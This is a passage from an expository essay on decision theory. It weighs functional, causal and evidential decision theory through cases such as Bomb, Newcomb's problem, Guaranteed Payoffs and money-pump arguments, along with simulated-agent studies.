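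FDT recommends Left only because the predictor's error rate is tiny. If a life is valued at $10 million, Left is the better policy only when the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. If the predictor erred 1 percent of the time, the Left policy would cost $100,000 in expectation, and an FDT agent would pay for Right instead.

The objection does not depend on the outcome being horrific. Another commenter on the critique suspects that people judge tiny chances of terrible outcomes badly, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Left is then the better policy whenever the predictor's error rate is below one in eleven, but an agent who follows it and sees that Left carries the fine pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. In an example from Schwarz, an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and she knows that no one will ever blackmail her again. FDT recommends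 refusing, because an extremely reliable blackmailer would probably not have targeted someone who refuses. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. Schwarz replies that the agent can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

### A case that almost never arises

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that this is correct. Someone who takes Left will find it empty in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, so a critic who looks only at that one case ignores nearly all of the policy's results. The post quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares the critic to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it. Abram Demski similarly compares the agent to a gambler who was right to take a bet at excellent odds, even though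 she now knows she lost.

But the passengers did not know when they boarded that the plane would crash, and the gambler bet before the dice fell. The agent in Bomb sees the bomb before she chooses. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that the rarity of her situation is irrelevant because she is certain what will happen if she takes Left. The comparisons would fit her better if being disposed to take Left were like having placed a bet she must now honour, but the two sides disagree about whether she must honour it.

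Demski also argues more generally that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge an agent by how well she does under that whole arrangement. If someone told the agent only that Left would kill her and Right would cost $100, without mentioning a predictor, FDT would recommend Right. CDT and EDT treat this as the same problem as Bomb, but FDT does not. FDT agents therefore still take into account what they know about payoffs, and they follow Guaranteed Payoffs when nothing else depends on how they would respond.

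Demski makes the same point in terms of game theory. FDT selects the best strategy for the game as a whole, whereas CDT requires each remaining part of the strategy to be best once the player has reached it. This explains FDT's advice but does not give the agent a reason to care about the rest of the game, which she knows she is not playing.

Bomb stipulates that the agent has not been misled about the predictor, but outside a thought experiment the rarity of the case would favour Right. An agent who is sure that she takes Left should see a bomb there only once in a trillion trillion cases. If she does see one, it is far more likely that someone has misled her about the predictor. Even an updateless agent can allow for this in advance. If she values her life at $10 million, and the prior probability that Left contains a bomb *whatever she would do* is above one in 100,000, her best policy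 is to take Right.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) denies that the agent knows she will burn. In its first case, Identical Rooms, Omega tosses a fair coin, puts the agent to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, and gives her a pill that makes her forget the events just before. She may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, so she should take it. Asking what she should do if the coin landed tails would not help her, because she cannot tell how it landed.

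According to the post, the agent in Bomb is in a similar position. The simulation also sees a bomb, so the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, taking Left burns nobody, and the real person finds the box empty and ends up with $100 more.

Suppose she accepts this, thinks that she is equally likely to be either, and cares about the real person's fate as much as her own. With a life worth $10 million, taking Left instead of Right changes her expected payoff by:

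0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $9,999,900 = −$4,999,900

By this calculation she should still pay for Right unless she is at least 99.999 percent sure that she is the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's critique argues that she should be that sure, because if she is someone who takes Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real person almost never does. But this argument works only if she already expects to take Left. If she expects to take Right, the real person will see a bomb as well, and she has no reason to think she is the simulation. A causalist could therefore settle on either box, depending on what she expects to do. An evidentialist would take Left, because if she does, the real person almost certainly finds an empty box.

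One way to restore the agent's certainty, suggested by a commenter on the 2025 post, is for the predictor to analyse her brain instead of simulating her. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* stipulates that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows she is not the simulation. A commenter on that post replies that if she can tell the difference, the simulation is a poor model of her. This does not follow, since an unconscious simulation could still process the same information, call itself conscious and choose the same box.

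Like Neal's simulation argument for one-boxing, this argument works only if a simulated agent would care what happens to the real person. If she cares only about herself, she should take Right however likely she is to be the simulation. A commenter who prefers updateless decision theory concedes that the theory cannot represent such selfishness, because it evaluates whole histories of the world and so makes an agent care about her copies. The commenter thinks this limitation matters for a theory meant for human beings.

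An agent who does not know whether she is the simulation is uncertain what her acts will bring about, so Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply to her. The argument therefore gives no reason to violate the principle. If she is certain that she is the real person, FDT still recommends Left, so its defenders need another justification for that choice.

### Paying after losing the toss

Vaniver accepts the certainty and rejects the principle. In his example, a good predictor offers the agent a fair coin toss at favourable odds. If she calls it correctly, she may demand $2. If she calls it wrongly, he asks her for $1, and she can refuse to pay. The predictor pays her only if he expects that she would have paid him after losing. Before the toss, the policies are worth:

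EU(pay after losing) = 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

EU(refuse after losing) = $0

If she loses, then under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep her dollar, since paying it brings her nothing. But an agent who always follows the principle also never collects the $2. Vaniver objects that the principle stops her from cooperating with herself across the different ways the coin could have landed. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure with larger sums.

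The example shows that following the principle has a disadvantage, which its defenders can accept. Binding herself to pay before the toss would not violate the principle, because she would then have no choice about handing over the dollar. But if she can still refuse, she has no more reason to pay than Omega's victim had.

Several commenters on MacAskill's critique appeal to Parfit's hitchhiker, a case where more people share their judgement. If the driver is never wrong and the agent is already in the city, she knows that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs nothing. Anyone who thinks she should pay seems to have already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs. But if that judgement rests on her promise, it need not conflict with the principle, because paying has the highest utility when keeping her word is worth more than $1,000 to her.

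*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a version of the driver case without a promise. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9 percent of the time wakes an agent only if he expects her to painfully cut off her own leg thirty years later. Waking up is worth far more to her than the leg. Thirty years have now passed. An updateless agent cuts off her leg for the same reason that she pays the driver, although nobody helped her expecting anything in return and nobody will benefit. If this seems absurd, the judgement that she should pay the driver probably depends largely on gratitude and good faith.

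An everyday example from the same comments is a suspect who refuses to answer questions. When she is innocent, she would do better to say so. But if she always says so when she is innocent, her silence will reveal her guilt when she is guilty, so she refuses every time. This policy is sensible, but it does not count against Guaranteed Payoffs if she expects more questions, because her silence today then protects her later. MacAskill rules out such later benefits by making his agent the last person in the universe.

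### Which theories keep the principle

Suppose the agent is certain that the state is s, and would remain certain of it on the supposition that she chooses any of her acts. Then every probability in the earlier formulas is 1 for s and 0 for the other states, so:

U(x) = V(x) = u(x, s)

C(x) = u(x, s) − b(s)

R(x, y) = u(x, s) − u(y, s)

CDT and EDT rank acts by their utility in s. Benchmark theory subtracts the same number from every act, which leaves their order unchanged, as long as Wedgwood's exclusions have not removed the best act. In MaxRat, R(x, y) is positive when x has the higher utility, and R(y, x) is its negative, so x wins. With more than two options, the pairwise results cannot form a cycle, and the act with the highest utility beats all the others. The theories that compare options in pairs therefore satisfy the principle too.

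For the agent in Bomb, with her life worth $10 million, the scores are:

| Theory | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| CDT and EDT | −$10,000,000 | −$100 |
| Benchmark theory | −$4,999,950 | +$4,999,950 |
| MaxRat | −$9,999,900 | +$9,999,900 |
| FDT, choosing a policy in advance | −$10⁻¹⁷ | About −$100 |

FDT differs because it does not use what the agent sees to rule out the other states. The updateful FDT in MacDermott and colleagues' classification does rule them out, and it recommends Right, because once the bomb is certain to be in Left, no output of the function is better than paying $100. So subjunctive dependence alone does not make a theory violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

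Updateless EDT and FDT both recommend Left. Updateless CDT does too, unless MacAskill's long-dead predictor acted before the agent had any decision rule that could influence the prediction.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommends Left, according to the 2026 post on commitment. McClennen's resolute chooser takes Left if she adopted that plan earlier, but she has no plan to follow if she didn't expect the boxes. Gauthier's later view appears to recommend Right even to someone who planned to take Left, because without the plan she would have paid $100 and lived.

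A supporter of FDT might object that Guaranteed Payoffs does not apply, because the bomb's presence depends on her decision function and so is not part of a state of nature. But she agrees that she cannot now *cause* the bomb to disappear, and she is certain what either act will do. Redefining "state of nature" would let her accept the wording of the principle while still choosing to burn to death to save $100.

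### Knowing which option is best

MaxRat keeps Guaranteed Payoffs when the agent is certain of the state whichever act she supposes. Spencer objects that it nevertheless conflicts with a platitude about *knowledge*. Gallow, who defends MaxRat, states the principle as follows:

*Knowingly* is the principle that it is permissible to choose an option if you know both that you will choose it and that it is better than every other option available to you.

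In Gallow's example, Amelia must choose between envelopes a and b. Yesterday her fairy godfather predicted her choice, and she is certain that he was right. He put $1 in a if he predicted a, or $2 in b if he predicted b, and left the other envelope empty. Supposing she takes a, a is $1 better than b, and supposing she takes b, b is $2 better than a. MaxRat therefore requires her to take b.

Now suppose Amelia knows that she will take a, because she has firmly resolved to and always carries out her firm resolutions. Since she also knows that the prediction is correct, she can work out that a contains $1 and b contains nothing. *Knowingly* permits her to take a, but MaxRat forbids it. CDT permits a if she is confident enough that she will take it. For instance, if she is 80 percent sure, a is worth $0.80 and b $0.40.

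If Amelia is *certain* that she will take a, she is also certain that b is empty, and Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to take a. Gallow points out that MaxRat may then give no advice. An agent who gives b a probability of zero may have no credences conditional on taking b, which are needed to calculate R(b, a). Some accounts of probability do supply these credences. If Amelia is then still sure that b would contain $2 on the supposition that she takes it, MaxRat requires her to take b, which violates Guaranteed Payoffs. EDT and benchmark theory violate it too, because they use the same conditional probabilities. Similarly, a one-boxer who is certain of both her choice and the predictor's success is certain that the million is there, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to take both boxes. CDT avoids the difficulty because it uses only her present credences about the state.

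### A one percent doubt

Gallow agrees that MaxRat conflicts with *Knowingly* but argues that CDT does too. Casey must choose between envelopes c and d, and he is certain that his fairy godmother predicted his choice correctly. If she predicted c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she predicted d, she put $100 in d and nothing in c. Casey is 99 percent sure that he will take c, so his causal expected utilities are:

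U(c) = 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $0 = $0.99

U(d) = 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $100 = $1

CDT therefore requires d. Spencer's own two-option rule also requires d, because d looks better now and would still look better if Casey chose it. But suppose Casey takes c, and his evidence lets him know in advance that he will. He then knows that c contains $1 and d contains nothing, so under *Knowingly* he may take c. If 99 percent confidence seems too little for knowledge, we can set his doubt at one in a million and the prize in d at $1,000,000, and CDT will still favour d by a millionth of a dollar.

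Spencer could deny that Casey knows which envelope is better, since he claims in a footnote that an agent cannot know that x is better than y if y has the higher expected utility. This reply would protect CDT but not MaxRat, since a has the higher expected utility when Amelia is confident of taking it. Gallow answers with an example about height. Grant is certainly 6 feet tall. Emilia is 5 feet tall unless a ray gun has made her grow to 200 feet, which is 1 percent likely. Her expected height of 6.95 feet is greater than Grant's, although he is almost certainly taller. If someone can know that the ray gun was not used, she can know that Grant is taller.

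Other ways of denying Casey's knowledge seem to help MaxRat as much as they help CDT. Some philosophers think a person cannot know what she will do while she is deliberating, but that would apply to Amelia as well. Others think a person knows something only if it is rational for her to act as though it were true. A supporter of MaxRat can then deny that it is rational for Amelia to act as though she will take *a*. If knowledge requires complete certainty, CDT no longer conflicts with *Knowingly* in Casey's case, but MaxRat may not conflict with it in Amelia's case either, because MaxRat may give her no advice.

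Gallow thinks *Knowingly* is hardly more compelling than a slightly stronger principle, *Knowing*, which drops the condition that you know what you will choose. It permits you to choose any option that you know is better than every other. Spencer rejects this principle because of cases like Imogen's. She must choose between envelopes i and j, and a fairy godfather has again predicted her choice correctly:

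| | He predicted i | He predicted j |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope i | $0 | $2 |
| Envelope j | $10 | $1 |

Neither choice is ratifiable, so Spencer's theory compares what Imogen gets from each envelope if she takes it. She gets nothing from i and $1 from j, so the theory requires her to take j. But if she knows she will take j, she knows that i contains $2 and j only $1. The theory therefore forbids her from taking i even though she knows it is better. This does not violate *Knowingly*, because i is not the option she knows she will choose. Gallow sees little reason to insist on *Knowingly* after giving up *Knowing*.

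He explains both failures by arguing that people can know things they are not completely certain of, and that a small doubt can matter if a lot depends on it. For example, it can be rational to buy insurance even if you know you will not need it. Suppose a fire has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would cost $300,000. A $250 policy then saves $50 on average, although a homeowner may know that her house will not burn down. Spencer would say that if the policy is worth buying, she does not know this.

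The same point limits MacAskill's suggestion that Guaranteed Payoffs could cover agents who are only nearly certain. A version that required Casey to take c whenever he was 99 percent sure it was better would conflict with expected utility, because it would ignore how much more d might contain. The doubt has to be small relative to the stakes, as it easily is in Bomb. If the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the note is false and Left is empty, taking Left has an expected cost of $9.9 million, compared with $100 for Right.

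## Judging decision theories by how well their followers do

Guaranteed Payoffs and *Knowingly* test a theory one choice at a time, by whether its advice is acceptable given what the agent knows. Many one-boxers prefer to judge a theory by how much its followers end up with. The result of that test depends on which people one compares, and on what one supposes would have been different if they had chosen otherwise. The test is therefore less neutral than it looks, even though every theory here is supposed to help an agent get what she wants.

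### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Most people who take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with a million dollars, and most who take both leave with a thousand, as everyone can foresee. One-boxers therefore taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that he and his allies never had a choice about the million. It wasn't there when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people he expected to act irrationally. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the one-boxer's choice does not cause the reward.

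On this view, comparing the two groups is like comparing the spending of heirs and paupers, because nearly all the one-boxers had $1,001,000 in front of them and nearly all the two-boxers had $1,000. Among people with the same amount in front of them, those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take only one.

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers should at least accept that a good enough predictor can always arrange for rational people to be poor. He concluded, with regret, that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone he expects to do what EDT forbids. If EDT forbids taking one box, one-boxers can expect the million, so EDT recommends taking one. If it forbids taking both, two-boxers can expect the million, so EDT recommends taking both. If it forbids neither, nobody gets a million, and taking both is $1,000 better,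 so EDT does forbid taking one. Every case leads to a contradiction, so an evidentialist can never be sure, as she chooses, that only the act she considers irrational will make her rich. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, and Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, agrees that the argument does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

Evidentialists can face the same taunt in the transparent Newcomb problem, where they would take both boxes and so usually find the second one empty. Lewis's proof does not rule this out, because it concerns what the agent expects when she chooses. Someone who sees that the box is full expects the same million whatever she does. If an evidentialist replies that there was no million for her to take, she is making the same reply Lewis made.

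### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument against both standard theories. They accept that someone can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet and does very well if a predictor pays exactly the people who follow it. They therefore restrict the test to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will predictably take only that box, whatever her reasons. A problem in which a mind reader pays only followers of EDT is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival.

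Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition of a fair problem is informal, and a footnote describes a case it handles badly. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but the FDT agent always suffers it, while followers of other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think that, for a proper comparison, a causalist should face a copy of a causalist, but they have no general method for converting one problem into the other. Without such a method, it is hard to tell whether a problem is unfair or FDT does badly in it. Bomb, in which an FDT agent knowingly burns to death to save $100, seems fair by their definition. FDT loses there if one counts only the agent who sees the bomb, but not if one counts everyone who might have faced the boxes.

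MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that "utility achieved" has no settled meaning in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. At different points, they discuss the utility FDT agents get over their lives, the average utility these agents would get if they faced a dilemma repeatedly, and how well these agents would do in worlds other than their own.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows how far apart these can be. A blackmailer's program will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even with the letter in her hand, and loses the million. (The paper adds that she would pay if the error rate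 were 0.011 percent, but refusing would then cost only $110. The figure should be 0.11 percent.)

MacAskill thinks most remarks by FDT's proponents are best read as claiming that FDT is the best *decision procedure* to have, which he distinguishes from a *criterion of rightness*. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who wants to win needs rules of thumb about openings and rooks. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so on this reading FDT is not a rival to them. He adds that FDT might not be the best procedure either, because that depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, almost any other theory would be better. No human brain could carry out any of these theories' calculations from moment to moment, so the most successful procedure would be a collection of rough rules. He thinks restricting the test to fair problems doesn't help,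 because causalists hold that two-boxing *does* have the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

MacAskill's conclusion that FDT does badly on every precise version of the criterion is too strong. Abram Demski proposed judging a policy by its expected utility according to the credences that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objected that if an agent's earlier credences favoured avocado sandwiches, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus, this criterion seems to require avocado. Demski replied that the policy "take whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility by the earlier credences than "always take avocado", so she should take hummus. Demski is right, and on his reading an updateless version of FDT does as well as any theory can in a problem with one agent. But it does so because the test scores policies by the same credences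 that the updateless rule uses to choose them, so someone who doubts that she should choose by those credences will also doubt the test.

MacAskill would apply CDT to everything, including acts, characters and rules. On this *global* version of CDT, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right kind of person to be is someone who cooperates.

### One calculation with three answers

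Newcomb's problem shows how these evaluations come apart. Suppose something switches from one-boxing to two-boxing, and let Δ be the amount by which the switch raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. The switch gains the $1,000 in the transparent box and reduces the chance of the million by Δ:

Gain from two-boxing = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ

Two-boxing does better if Δ is below 0.001. If only the *act* changes, after the forecast, Δ is zero. If the agent's *disposition* changes before the forecast, and the predictor detects dispositions with 99 percent accuracy, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A change in the *theory that everyone follows* can have a different effect, because some predictors respond to the population but not to the individual. The table gives the gain from two-boxing with three predictors: one who reads dispositions, one who applies a fixed rule about birthplaces,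 and Neal's impersonal predictor, who fills every box or none according to what most people would do.

| What switches to two-boxing | Reads dispositions | Uses birthplace | Uses the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One act, after the forecast | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| One person's disposition, before it | −$979,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Everyone's theory, before it | −$979,000 | +$1,000 | −$999,000 |

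A causalist and a functional decision theorist can agree about every figure here, but they disagree about which row should guide a person standing in front of the boxes. The second and third rows also differ in the last column. Someone facing the impersonal predictor should want everybody to be a one-boxer, but she gains nothing by becoming one herself.

### Making everyone follow the same theory

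In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes the bottom row as an objective measure of performance. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would produce the highest average utility. The measure for a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility if everyone followed d. The formula above is his result for Newcomb's problem, where CDT does better than EDT if Δ is below the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

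Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, on which an agent chooses whatever would be best for her in particular, according to her own model of each act's effects on her. He defines CDT in terms of average effects across the population. Suppose that 70 percent of people would be better off smoking and 30 percent would be better off abstaining. If everyone followed CDT in his sense, everyone would smoke and 70 percent would get their better outcome, whereas everyone would get their better outcome if they all followed personal decision theory.

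He proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, assuming that the models people need to apply their theory are correct and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it recommends. On the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice, such as EDT.

The proof depends largely on the first assumption. For a follower of personal decision theory, a correct model predicts exactly what she would get from each act. A follower of CDT, as Sjölander defines it, needs to know only the averages. But the usual formula for CDT already uses the agent's own credences, so if she knew exactly what smoking would do to her, CDT would recommend the same act as personal decision theory. The proof therefore shows the value of personal information more than the merits of a new theory.

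The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem whenever the theory people follow influences the forecast directly. Personal decision theory recommends two-boxing there, and Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories with the same advice alike, so it does exactly as well as CDT. It does worse than EDT if Δ is above 0.001. He adds that a theory that tells people to randomise might do better than all three. For example, if the predictor forecasts the more likely choice and fills the boxes accordingly, people who take both boxes 49 percent of the time get $1,000,490 on average.

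An evidentialist has a further reason to reject the measure, because it depends on what enforcing a theory would *cause*. EDT recommends one-boxing if one-boxers are much more likely than two-boxers to find a full box. If birthplace explains the whole difference, making everyone follow EDT would not change the forecasts and would cost each person $1,000. A causalist would say this shows EDT's mistake, but an evidentialist already denies that causal effects are the right standard.

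The model also assumes that people act independently of one another, but some of the strongest arguments for FDT concern groups. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and each expects the others to stay at home, nobody votes. If they all follow FDT and know that the others do too, they all vote, and each gains $999,000.

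### Simulated agents

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated the evolution of 10,000 agents who played the prisoner's dilemma. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with the defectors representing CDT. Two cooperators got 7 each, two defectors got 4 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got 10 while the cooperator got 1. Each player received a signal that identified the opponent's type correctly 90 percent of the time. In each generation, the program paired the players at random 100 times, copied 1 percent of them, removed 1 percent and assigned a random type to 0.1 percent. High scorers were more likely to be copied, and low scorers were more likely to be removed.

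The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the opponent as another FDT agent. In the first generation, this gave them an average score of 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they went on to take over the population. When the signal was right 60 percent of the time or less, they always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. Accuracy of about 65 percent was enough to give them an advantage. They also took over when CDT agents greatly outnumbered them at the start, but only because mutation kept adding FDT agents until there were enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

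Topper's second game was the transparent Newcomb problem, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who was right 99 percent of the time. FDT spread so fast that it took over within 200 generations even when the population started with only CDT agents. In six runs with random prizes and accuracies, FDT quickly took over in three, and the least accurate predictor among those three was right about 69 percent of the time.

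In the third game, each player picked a number between 0 and 100, trying to match two thirds of the average pick. With equal numbers of FDT, CDT and random players, the FDT agents picked 21.05, which was exactly right, and the CDT agents picked 23.68. The population settled at about 78 percent FDT and 22 percent CDT.

The set-up guarantees much of this. In the guessing game, Topper made the CDT agents ignore one another when they estimated the average, although CDT allows an agent to predict what other CDT agents will guess. He concedes that this makes their behaviour "rather shallow". In the prisoner's dilemma, the signal reveals an opponent's *type*, not what she will do, so FDT agents defect against unconditional cooperators who would have cooperated with them. That game is not fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. Any agents programmed to cooperate with their own kind and defect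 against everyone else would have done equally well, whatever their theory of rational choice.

The transparent Newcomb game avoids this difficulty because its predictor forecasts acts. But in the simulation, agents reproduce according to what their dispositions earn (the second row of the table). A causalist can accept that one-boxers would outbreed her in a world full of such predictors, just as Lewis accepted that one-boxers would be richer.

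Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested a learning program on Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian* agents consider a set of hypotheses to which they may be unable to assign probabilities, and choose the policy with the best worst case. The transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The predictor had access to the agent's policy, which was a probability p of taking one box. If α is the predictor's accuracy, she forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the policy earned on average:

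10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes expected earnings by 20α − 11, which is zero when α is 0.55. At that accuracy, every policy earns an average of $5.50. The best policy is to always take one box when accuracy is higher and to always take both when it is lower. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the forecast depended on the policy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty that called for worst-case reasoning. Any method that compared policies by this formula would have switched at 0.55, and so would EDT, since (2α − 1) × $10 exceeds $1 above that point. They acknowledge that an evidentialist would also take one box, but maintain that their agent does so "for the correct reason". The experiment cannot show this,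 because both reasons lead to the same choice.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which an agent who follows causal decision theory loses money on average, whereas in Newcomb's problem she may gain less than other people but doesn't lose money she already had. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted the agent would not buy. His predictions are right 75 percent of the time, and the agent cannot randomise her choice in a way he can't predict.

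Let p₁ and p₂ be the agent's credences that the seller predicted the first box and the second. The first box contains money with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. These add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. By CDT, that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and the agent should buy a box. But whichever box she buys has only a 25 percent chance of containing money, so on average she loses:

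0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller predicts the agent's choice on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The agent knows that she will follow CDT on Tuesday, buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, and she cannot commit to doing otherwise. She therefore pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

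This problem also affects some of CDT's rivals. Suppose the seller's errors are split equally between the other two predictions. Someone who buys a box then thinks she would have done $0.25 better by buying nothing, while someone who buys nothing thinks either box would have gained her about $1.63. The second mistake is larger, so graded ratifiability recommends buying a box. Wedgwood's benchmark theory does too, although both theories recommend the safe envelope in the Frustrater's game. EDT recommends buying nothing, as does FDT if the seller's prediction depends on the agent's decision function.

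A seller who is right only 51 percent of the time can still make a profit by putting $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. People are predictable enough for that, which answers a causalist who objects that nobody can predict her well enough. One rock-paper-scissors program, for example, has won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents. The agent could protect herself from the original offer by tossing a coin, but the seller could respond by emptying the boxes if she sees the agent randomise. The agent would then have a causal reason not to randomise, and would face the original problem again.

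The better reply is to accept the loss but deny that it is irrational. Paying $0.20 on Monday is sensible given what the agent will do on Tuesday, and even an evidentialist would pay if she expected to follow CDT the next day. On Tuesday, the causalist buys the box that looks best given what she cannot change. James Joyce similarly defends two-boxing as making the best of one's situation.

In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer agrees that a sure loss need not be irrational, and illustrates this with a variation on one of Arif Ahmed's cases. An agent takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Whatever the opaque box holds, she gains $25 if she takes one box and bets that he was wrong, and loses $15 if she takes both and bets that he was right. CDT can lead her to the second sequence. Once she has chosen, betting that the predictor was right is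 clearly better on any theory. Knowing that she will bet this way, and thinking that the opaque box is equally likely to hold a $50 prize or a $50 debt, she values taking one box at −$25 and taking both at −$15. Spencer compares her earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, because each makes the better choice by her own credences, whatever the other does, but together they do badly.

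Spencer thinks this defence fails in another case, *Two Rooms*. Room 1 contains $35. In Room 2, the agent plays the Frustrater's game, with $40 in an envelope and a total of $100 in two boxes. An agent who knows that she follows CDT expects to pass over the envelope and pick an empty box, so she enters Room 1 and takes the $35. This violates what he calls the *Guaranteed Principle*, that a rational agent prefers a decision in which some option is sure to pay $40 to one in which every option pays $35. Her earlier and later selves are not in conflict this time. If both think the $100 is equally likely to be in either box, they agree that entering Room 2 and taking a box is worth $50, and entering and taking the envelope is worth $40.

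Spencer thinks the agent is right to choose Room 1, given how she would behave in Room 2, and that her mistake is being disposed to behave that way. A causalist who still considers it rational to take a box in Room 2 has to say that a perfectly rational agent can need protection from her own rational choices. Evidentialists who would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem are in a similar position.
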